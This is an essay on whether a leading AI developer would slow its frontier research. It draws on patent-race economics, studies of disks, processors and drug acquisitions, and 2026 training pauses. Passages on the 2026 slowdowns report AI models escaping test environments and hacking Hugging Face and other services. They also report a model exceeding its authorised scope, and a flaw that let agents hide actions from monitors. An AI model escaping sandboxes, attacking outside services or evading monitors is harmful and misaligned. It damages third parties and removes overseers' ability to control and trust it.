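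A threatened monopolist sometimes does best by not innovating at all. In *Forgoing invention to deter entry*, Creane and Miyagiwa studied an entrant that can copy the incumbent's old technology, perhaps because the patent has expired. Production costs vary unpredictably, but they rise and fall together for firms using the same technology. If the incumbent keeps the old technology, its costs are low whenever the entrant's are, so the entrant gains less from expanding at those times and earns a lower average profit. If entering is neither very cheap nor very expensive, this can be enough to keep the entrant out, and the incumbent may then reject a better technology that costs nothing to develop. An AI leader could use this strategy only if its rivals were unable to build anything better than a copy of its current model, and several of them clearly can.

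### Far ahead or nearly level

In Reinganum's model the incumbent leads the market but has no head start on the next advance, because past research doesn't affect anyone's chance of making it. A frontier AI developer usually has both advantages. It earns money from its current model, and its staff, data, chips and half-finished work give it a head start on the next one.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, modelled races in which past research does count. In the simplest, the firm with more experience always has the better chance of succeeding, and two firms that both stay in until the end would both lose money. Even a tiny head start is then enough to drive the follower out. The follower knows that the leader will be first to reach the level of experience at which staying in is profitable, so it will eventually have to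 quit. Any money it spent until then would be wasted, so it quits at once, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. This can happen when research has two stages and luck decides which firm finishes the first stage sooner. If the follower makes the preliminary discovery first, the former leader may drop out. The follower may also overtake the leader when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader notices.

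Fudenberg and colleagues worked out the second possibility in detail. In each period, a firm can stand still, advance one step at a low cost, or advance two steps for more than twice that cost. It sees its rival's move only after the period ends. For illustration, suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 12.

If two firms each have six steps to go, both move at full speed. Each spends 36 over three periods for an even chance of winning 100, an expected gain of 14. If one firm has six steps to go and the other has eight, the follower quits. Because the leader no longer has a rival, it slows to one step per period, finishes in six periods instead of three, and gains 70 after costs.

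When the leader is one step ahead, both sides have to be unpredictable. The follower would sprint and draw level if the leader always walked, but it would quit if the leader always ran, and then the leader would rather walk. With these numbers, a leader with six steps to go walks 86 percent of the time, but a leader with four to go walks only 46 percent of the time, because the follower has more to gain from catching up near the end. A larger prize also makes the leader run more often.

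To have a secure lead, the leader must be further ahead than a rival can advance before the leader notices and responds. In the model, halving the delay in seeing each other's progress also halves the lead that makes a follower quit. Secrecy between developers therefore keeps a leader pushing, even if its actual lead is large.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985), gives a similar picture with a richer sequence of moves. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and the rival affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. A firm that is further from the finish can still make its rival give up if it values the prize more, is more patient, or makes progress more cheaply. The extra value that a threatened incumbent puts on winning may therefore help it to go slowly, because it makes the rival give up sooner.

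With uncertainty added, the rival doesn't give up so completely. In one of the models in Vickers's thesis, the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. Both firms work hard when they are close and much less hard once one pulls ahead, but neither stops until the race is won. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), also by Harris and Vickers, reports that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. In the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), the leader also does more research than the follower, and both speed up if the follower catches up.

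These leaders work harder than their followers, while Reinganum's incumbent works less hard than its challenger. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a head start in the race raises the return to effort, profits from the current product lower it, and a real leader has both. The argument about AI depends less on whether the leader outspends its nearest rival than on whether it would spend less if its lead were wider. In the race models, it would, once the rival's chances are poor enough.

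### Staying ahead of imitators

AI companies release new models every few months, so a race with a single finish line describes the industry poorly. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, models repeated innovation. In their theory, firms that are level innovate to escape competition with each other. Fiercer competition lowers their profits while they are level, so they gain more by pulling ahead. It also gives firms that have fallen behind less reward for catching up.

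The cost-cutting market shows both effects. Two firms start with unit costs of 60, and each advance lowers a firm's cost by 10. The table gives the change in yearly profit when the firms compete gently, by choosing quantities, and when they compete fiercely, by setting prices.

| Situation | Gain under gentle competition | Gain under fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level firm pulls one step ahead | 222 | 400 |
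| Firm one step behind catches up | 178 | 0 |
| Leader moves from one step ahead to two | 311 | 400 |
| Leader takes another step, and the follower then copies its previous method | 144 | 100 |
| Leader takes another step, when the follower would have caught up anyway | 267 | 500 |

Aghion and colleagues' basic model assumes that a leader can never be more than one step ahead, because the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances. The leader therefore gains nothing from another step and does no research. In this market, a leader facing the same imitation still gains from another step, but the gain drops from 311 to 144, or from 400 to 100. This kind of imitation is one of the clearest reasons in the theory for a leader to go slowly.

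This result is quite fragile, though, because it requires the follower to advance only when the leader does. In the bottom row, the follower catches up whether or not the leader moves, so the leader must take another step to stay ahead. Under fierce competition, that step is worth 500, more than any other in the table. Easy copying can therefore make a leader very slow or very fast, depending on whether standing still would stop the copying.

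Competition in the product market may also determine whether the same firm keeps winning. In a model of successive patent races, Vickers found that fierce competition can let one firm become increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead to frequent changes of leader. Later research has not produced a general law about leaders. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development*, a 2025 paper, summarises that research as showing that competition can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on the intensity of the rivalry, the type of technology and how the innovation process works.

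### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for a slow leader?

In the theory, the leader has most reason to go slowly when its rivals have given up, or are too far behind to get back into the race before it could react. It also goes more slowly when rivals' copying would end as soon as it stopped advancing. In late 2026, frontier AI was some way from either condition. Openly downloadable models were close behind closed ones, and their developers could keep advancing with their own research if the leader paused. PitchBook's estimate of how quickly a lead on benchmarks fades also suggests that followers were catching up rather than dropping out.

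Developers can't see each other's progress clearly. New data centres are hard to hide, but an improved training method or an unreleased model is easy to hide. A leader might believe it is a year ahead until a rival releases a model that shows otherwise. A leader that knows this has to act as though its lead is narrow, even when it looks wide.

The race models may overstate how readily a rival gives up, because they assume that second place pays nothing. An AI developer in second place can take in tens of billions of dollars a year, as OpenAI does, so it can afford to continue and hope to overtake the leader later. Such revenue should also make a race between evenly matched developers somewhat less desperate, because the one that falls behind would still earn a lot.

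Reinganum's mechanism could still make an AI leader slower than its challengers, particularly before an advance big enough to make existing models worthless. But major models take months rather than decades to develop, so the leader has little current profit to protect by delaying, and a single challenger at full speed would make it hurry. None of these economic models includes the chance that the advance itself ruins the winner, which a later section covers.

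A lead could still become secure, for instance if a developer's AI sped up its research so much that no rival could keep pace. In the race models, that developer would then slow down. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms that start level reach that point only through a burst of fast research, on which they spend, on average, as much as the monopoly is worth. The leader would have sped up the frontier before slowing down, so the months it could save by going slowly later would have to be weighed against the months lost in the sprint.

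## Have dominant firms in other industries innovated more slowly?

In economic theory, an incumbent has reasons both to wait and to hurry. To find out which are stronger in practice, economists have studied industries with good records of prices, sales and new products. In two of the most detailed studies, researchers build a model of how firms and customers make decisions, fit it to the industry's history, and then rerun that history with one condition changed. Nobody can check the altered history against real events, so the results depend on how accurate the model is.

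### Late movers in hard disks

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, asked why established hard disk drive makers adopted smaller drives more slowly than newcomers did. He concluded that the replacement effect, which he calls cannibalisation, explains at least 57 percent of the difference. It outweighed the incumbents' substantial cost advantage and their wish to move before their rivals.

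The working paper, Igami (2013), describes the data and gives somewhat different numbers. Igami used an annual trade publication to assemble a record of 178 firms over 23 years, during which the industry went through five disk sizes. Only about half of the firms that made one size ever made the next, and those that did were about two years later than newcomers. He modelled the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. For each year, he compared the share of entrants that had adopted the new drive with the share of incumbents that had, and averaged the gap over the first half of the period.

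| Simulated history | Average gap between entrants and incumbents, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.32 |
| No replacement effect | 5.27 |
| No pre-emption | 16.45 |
| Same development cost for both | 51.73 |

Igami removed the replacement effect by splitting every incumbent into two independent firms, one that sold old drives and one that was free to develop new ones. The gap fell by about half. When he removed pre-emption by having each firm ignore how its choices affected its competitors, the gap grew by 59 percent. So both of the opposing motives from the theory affected incumbents, and the replacement effect was strong enough to keep them behind.

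The last row needs careful interpretation. Igami estimated that adopting the new technology cost an incumbent 1.99 and an entrant 4.60, in the model's units, but the entrant's figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry. An entrant could recover 4.00 by selling its business, so the technology itself may have cost it only 0.60. Incumbents could enter the new market for less, but they may have been worse at innovating.

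An incumbent's estimated chance of switching to the new drives in a given year rose to 37 percent just before demand took off in 1988, then dropped to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the drives, and one more would have earned too little to justify the cost.

These results support the first two links of the argument about AI, but not the third. Entrants determined when the 3.5-inch drive arrived, and many of the slow incumbents disappeared along with demand for the old product. Igami also measured how soon firms brought to market a design the whole industry expected, which is closer to the release of an AI model than to a capability push. With so many competitors, no drive maker had anything like a secure lead.

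Later work on more concentrated markets comes a little closer to that condition. On his website, Igami summarises a study with Kosuke Uetake of the years when the disk industry shrank from a dozen global firms to three. They found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, which suggests that beyond some point an extra competitor made little difference. With two other co-authors, Igami also reports preliminary estimates that makers of flat display panels would have had more reason to innovate in 2001–2006 if some of them had not formed a price-fixing cartel. They are now overhauling that study, so the result may change.

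### Intel with and without AMD

A second study, *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011), points the other way. It examines personal computer processors, a market in which Intel and its smaller rival AMD made about 95 percent of sales. The data cover 48 quarters, from 1993 to 2004, and include prices, production costs, market shares, research spending, speed test scores and surveys of which processors people already owned.

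In Goettler and Gordon's model, each firm tries every quarter to improve its product's quality by one step of about 20 percent. Spending more on research raises its chance of success. The firm that is behind can improve more easily because it can learn from the leader. After fitting the model to the data, they removed AMD from it.

| Market | Steps gained at the frontier per quarter | Industry research spending per quarter |
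|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $1,672 million |
| A planner maximising the total benefit to buyers and firms | 0.869 | $6,672 million |

Without AMD as a competitor, Intel would have innovated 4.2 percent faster, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that a dominant firm innovates less once it has no rival. The gain is small, about two extra weeks of progress a year, even though research spending would have doubled. If AI research has similarly steep diminishing returns, a large cut in a leader's capability push might slow the frontier only slightly.

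The explanation is that processors are durable goods, which keep working for years after purchase. People in the study upgraded every 3.3 years on average, and replacements made up 82 percent of personal computer purchases in 2004. Intel's new chips therefore had to compete with its older ones, even when it had no rival.

In Goettler and Gordon's model, a monopolist has a stronger reason to improve its product than a firm with a competitor does, because it keeps more of the value of each upgrade. Suppose a customer owns a processor worth 300 to them. They would pay nothing for another that is no better, so a monopolist that stops improving its product soon has few people left to sell to. If Intel were a monopolist, it could charge this customer up to 60 for a processor worth 360. But if AMD offers one worth 350 at a price of 20, Intel can charge only 30.

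The durability of chips also weakens the replacement effect. If Intel stopped advancing, it would lose most of its sales once its customers owned its latest chips, so s, the share of present profit it would keep, is close to zero.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Igami compared incumbents with entrants in the same market, whereas Goettler and Gordon compared Intel facing a rival with Intel facing none. These comparisons can give different results, as they do in Reinganum's model, so neither finding refutes the other.

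Hard disks are durable too, but a better disk rarely persuaded anyone to replace a computer. According to Igami, the processor and operating system largely determined when people replaced their computers, so he took the timing of those purchases as given. Intel could lead people to buy sooner with a better processor, whereas a new drive mostly changed which drive went into a computer that somebody was going to buy anyway, and it often displaced one of the same maker's older drives.

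Goettler and Gordon also found conditions that reverse their result. A monopolist would innovate more slowly than two competing firms if first-time buyers arrived fast enough, because it would have less need to persuade existing owners to upgrade. It would also be slower if buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price. In *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption*, Copeland and a co-author studied an adjacent market and reached the more familiar conclusion that competition encourages adoption. They found that makers of IBM-compatible computers, who competed closely with one another, adopted new technology more often than Apple, which had its own platform, and they identified competition as the main reason.

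In the simulation closest to a secure lead, the weaker firm can't learn from the stronger. Two equally capable firms compete hard until one falls seven steps behind and gives up. The winner's rate of innovation then drops below 0.5 steps a quarter, compared with 0.624 for Intel alone. It no longer fears being overtaken, and the beaten rival still sells its old product, which holds down the price of an upgrade. So Goettler and Gordon's model produces a complacent leader only after a period of intense competition, and only when followers learn little or nothing from the leader. When followers learned as much as the data implied, the two firms usually stayed level or one step apart.

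### When an incumbent holds others back

A dominant firm may also affect its field's pace by controlling what other firms can do. In 1956, the American telephone monopoly Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the settlement to test whether those patents had been holding others back. They compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners.

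In a 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that free access to Bell's patents increased follow-on innovation by 17 percent, and they attributed the increase mainly to young and small companies. In the published version, they found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Free patents apparently weren't enough to open Bell's own market, perhaps because competitors still had trouble selling equipment there.

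The study supports the idea that an incumbent can slow a field without slowing its own research, but it gives little evidence of how hard Bell itself was working. It also measures citations in later patents, which are only a loose proxy for technical progress. In a 2026 study of display panels, Igami and his co-authors found that counts of patents and citations did not predict when firms introduced new products and processes. A 17 percent rise in citations therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the technology advanced 17 percent faster.

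A firm can hold back a rival more directly by buying its project and closing it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the drug industry acquisitions in their sample were of this kind. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which competition authorities would have examined them.

In an earlier version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues used the histories of more than 60,000 drug projects to check whether a project was less likely to continue after an acquisition, particularly if it overlapped with the buyer's own drugs. In a 2020 presentation, they estimated that the development rate of overlapping projects fell by 23.4 percent and that there were about 50 killer acquisitions a year. They also argued that buyers hadn't simply kept the better of two similar projects.

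The pattern fits Arrow's reasoning closely. Ederer and colleagues found the largest effect where the buyer faced weak competition or its patents had a long time left. In both cases the buyer could expect its existing profits to last, so it had more to lose from a new drug. Unlike the disk makers, these incumbents could stop the newcomer's innovation as well as hold back their own.

But most acquisitions were not of this kind, and drug patents make the tactic unusually effective. A company that buys the patent on a promising compound can keep everyone else from developing it for years. An AI leader that bought and closed a rival would own its models and computers, but the rival's researchers could leave and use much of what they knew elsewhere. Several other developers would still be working on similar systems.

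### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

The opposite danger is that an incumbent under threat hurries and neglects safety. A possible example is the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. When Boeing's European competitor, Airbus, brought out the more fuel-efficient A320neo, Boeing responded with the MAX, the twelfth new version of a design it had sold for half a century. Its flight-control software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

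A US House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee identified five main factors, the first of which was production pressures, including the pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes* quotes the committee's finding of "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to match the Airbus plane. According to ASIS International's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*, competition led Boeing to cut costs and avoid anything that would slow production.

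The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) supports the claim that a rival's product made Boeing hurry and that the hurry contributed to the crashes, but it rejects any single cause. It also attributes the crashes to faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management, and weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, which it describes as too close to the company. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is one party's account, though they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

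Some of those failings could occur just as easily at a firm without a serious rival. A secure leader might have even more influence over its regulator, and managers can hide problems to protect profits as well as to beat a rival. Pressure from Airbus also made a release more urgent without necessarily making the underlying technology advance faster, because Boeing hurried by modifying an old design.

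### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AI customers mostly rent access to a model, paying by subscription or by the amount of text processed. A monopolist that rents out its product can keep earning income from an old model, whereas Intel needed a better processor to make its next sale. That makes Arrow's replacement effect more relevant to AI than the Intel result suggests. Openly downloadable models are more like processors, since anyone who has one can keep using it, and a leader must offer customers at least as much as these models do.

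The rapid growth of the AI market also resembles the conditions in which Goettler and Gordon's monopolist becomes the slower innovator. But AI followers learn a great deal from leaders, and in Goettler and Gordon's simulations, such learning kept rivals competing and prevented a lead from becoming secure. The disk industry seems the closest match to AI in late 2026, because its established firms had profits to protect and there were enough challengers to make the next generation of products without them.

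None of the statistical studies measures a risk that falls on everyone. Igami counted gains to buyers and firms, less the cost of innovation, and so did Goettler and Gordon, so their totals include faster innovation as a benefit to weigh against that cost. In the Intel study, a planner maximising this total would advance the frontier 45 percent faster than Intel and AMD did. If each step also carried some chance of a catastrophe, the best pace could be much slower than the planner's, but neither study contains the information needed to work out how much slower.

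## What have AI developers done when they were ahead?

Frontier AI has had commercial leaders for only a few years, so there is much less evidence about it than about disks or processors. Most of the evidence comes from company statements and news reports, which give a model's release date but little information about how hard its developer was already working on the next one.

### How long leads last

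Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by the summer of 2026 first place had changed hands 17 times. The median model held first place for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

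A model can lose first place to its own developer's next release, so some companies may have led for longer than any one of their models did. The index also leaves out unreleased models, which count towards the frontier as defined here. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so OpenAI's lead may have begun earlier than the index shows.

First place doesn't show the size of the gap either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The passage appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Amodei was explaining how much his company would lose from a six-week delay, and a narrow gap makes that loss look larger, but the frequent changes at the top of the index also suggest that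 the gap is narrow.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described the market after GPT-4 as fiercely competitive, though they thought economies of scale might concentrate it later. No lasting leader had emerged by 2026. GPT-4's year-long lead is the only one that looks like the secure lead the argument depends on, and rivals closed that gap too.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

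Google's early lead is harder to measure, because it rested on models that the public couldn't use. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In May 2021 the company presented LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation, but didn't offer it as a product. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two LaMDA engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pressed for a release and left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

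Google kept doing capability research while it held LaMDA back from public release. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Google's caution delayed products, but there is little sign that it slowed progress in frontier capabilities.

Several motives could explain why Google held back its chatbot. Executives told the engineers that it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a small start-up did, according to CNBC. Google also earned about $162 billion from search in 2022, nearly all of it from advertising, and a chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for advertisements. Holding back to protect that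 revenue would be an example of Arrow's replacement effect, but nobody outside the company can tell how much this motive influenced the decision.

Google's response to ChatGPT gives a better clue. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within about three weeks. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Its publicity for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly 100 billion dollars of market value in a day. In April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

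Google's caution gave way within weeks of ChatGPT's success, which makes it look more like complacency than restraint. But ChatGPT had also reduced the risk to Google's reputation from releasing a chatbot that made mistakes, because millions of people were already happily using one.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that Google's head start should have been worth years. He adds that Google later recovered, perhaps to first place by some measures, and then fell behind again, which he attributes to some mixture of internal politics, lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI. A leader can therefore lose ground without choosing to slow down.

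### OpenAI after GPT-4

The industry came closest to testing the argument during the year when GPT-4 was the leading model. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. That November, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper to use and could process much longer documents. The same month, Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, but the model didn't come out until August 2025.

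A complacent leader might well behave like this, improving a successful product and leaving its successor for later, but there are other explanations. Chips were scarce in 2023, which could have delayed a much larger training run. OpenAI was also training models to reason at length before answering, a different way to improve them that led to o1 in 2024. And Altman had a reason to sound unhurried, since an open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4.

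I don't think OpenAI's year without releasing a better model shows that its capability push weakened, because a developer working as fast as it could on a larger model could also have taken more than a year to release it.

By late 2025 OpenAI had an enormous number of users but no longer had a clear technical lead. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and at the start of December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo reported by The Information and The Wall Street Journal. He told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's quality and to put off work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

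OpenAI postponed new sources of income to protect the customers it already had, which is roughly how theory predicts a threatened incumbent will act. But the memo mostly concerned a product already in use. A model released about ten days later must have been nearly finished, so the alarm can't have much affected how quickly OpenAI developed it.

### Two models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Arrow's effect can't explain this delay, because Anthropic had no product and therefore no profits to replace. Its stated reason was to avoid pushing the public state of the art forward, and ChatGPT's success removed most of that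 reason.

By 2026 Anthropic had profits to protect. It kept its Mythos model from general release for four months for safety reasons, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Mythos could find software flaws without human help, which made it useful to attackers as well as defenders. Selected partners in Project Glasswing used a preview version to find and repair flaws before the public release.

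The delay may have done some good, because defenders seem to have used the extra months to find vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Mythos may not have found all of them, and a disclosed flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix.

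Amodei later wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). The company's revenue still rose rapidly in the second quarter, when most customers couldn't use its best model. Revenue might have grown even faster with an earlier release, but Anthropic could afford to wait while its other models sold so well.

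There is little sign that Anthropic slowed its research while it held Mythos back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses complaints about Anthropic from a critic, Nathan Calvin, including its in-house chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion, and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that the Mythos delay and several other choices cost the company a lot. He also thinks other considerations forced some of these choices, including ones the public couldn't easily see.

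### The slowdowns of 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers slowed some of their training as well as their releases. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also found early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

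On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. OpenAI had also put its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller runs to study how its models behaved. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

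The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, as The Tribune reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal.

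Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei described this as a precaution and wrote that no incident had caused it.

| Developer and dates | What slowed | What continued | When it ended |
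|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | General release of Mythos | Use by selected partners | June |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Smaller runs and tests | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security work | 1 October |
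| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model, by at least six weeks | Sales of existing models and safety research | Planned for January 2027 |

The pauses in training were short compared with the delay to Mythos. The median model spends seven weeks at the top of Epoch's index. Eleven days is less than a quarter of that time, while six weeks is most of it. A developer may make up some of the lost time later, because a model spends months in training and testing before release. Still, none of these companies was close to having a secure lead, so complacency is a poor explanation for what they did.

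OpenAI and Anthropic also used the time in ways that point to restraint, since a complacent developer would have no particular reason to prioritize safety work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the newly secured research environments first, while many Astra projects waited. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

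Some of OpenAI's precautions will continue to use resources after the pauses end. It now uses automated systems to monitor its models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access during training, and it estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a run needs 10,000 chips to generate a model's attempts at its tasks, monitoring would need about 2,000 more. Until OpenAI buys extra chips or finds a method that needs less computing power, it can't use those 2,000 chips for capability research.

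During the September pause, OpenAI also set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training. But the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

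The companies' statements show they were also worried about rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that there was great urgency both to advance the field and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company with that attitude could pause for a few weeks, but a much longer pause is hard to imagine.

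### Did anyone gain from the pauses?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later described the company's September pause as having come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's proposals.

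These releases don't show that rivals benefited from the pauses, because the developers must have started work on the models long before the pauses began. Showing a benefit would require evidence that customers moved from OpenAI to its competitors, or that a rival's next model arrived ahead of schedule. I know of no public evidence of either, and effects on models still in training would not yet be visible.

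Meta seemed the most likely to take advantage, at least judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. However, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had also delayed a model. So Meta rejected a collective slowdown but accepted, at least in that case, that a single developer might hold a model back.

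Siegler reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon, two of the richest companies in the industry, have said publicly that they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit from advances they don't make themselves, much like the incumbent in Salant's argument. But neither company leads the frontier, so their willingness to let others lead does little to slow progress there.

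### Does slowing down protect the leaders?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in their favour.

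Both companies later slowed some of their training without a law requiring it, so they did at least part of what Sacks demanded. But outsiders can't easily check how much they slowed. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knew when it originally meant to start pretraining, and that only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement can have legal consequences.

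Smaller developers fear that a general slowdown would keep the current leaders ahead. David Bellamy, who works at the UAE-supported Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that it is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He told WKAR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power, money and customers.

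Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, warned that companies shut out of a market this way may have to sell themselves to the incumbent or close.

These critics would gain from catching up, just as the leaders would gain from staying ahead, but their reasoning about a freeze is sound. A year-long freeze would leave Bellamy's institute six months behind and let the leaders sell their existing models for another year. It would strengthen the replacement effect by making present profits last longer. A freeze could therefore create the secure, relaxed incumbent that the market has so far not produced, and give it a reason to want the freeze extended.

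The objection is much weaker against a leader that slows down alone. If Anthropic stops for six weeks and Cohere doesn't, Cohere can narrow the gap, except to the extent that its progress depends on copying Anthropic's advances. A unilateral slowdown is less comfortable for the leader than a collective one, and less likely to last.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions made a similar complaint in a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that competitors may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The public endorsements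 of Amodei's essay are central to their case, but endorsing an essay falls short of agreeing to a schedule.

The plaintiffs dispute whether rivals may promise one another to slow down. They don't object if a company slows down on its own for safety, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, or if companies ask Congress or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So even if the plaintiffs win, a leader could still choose to slow down.

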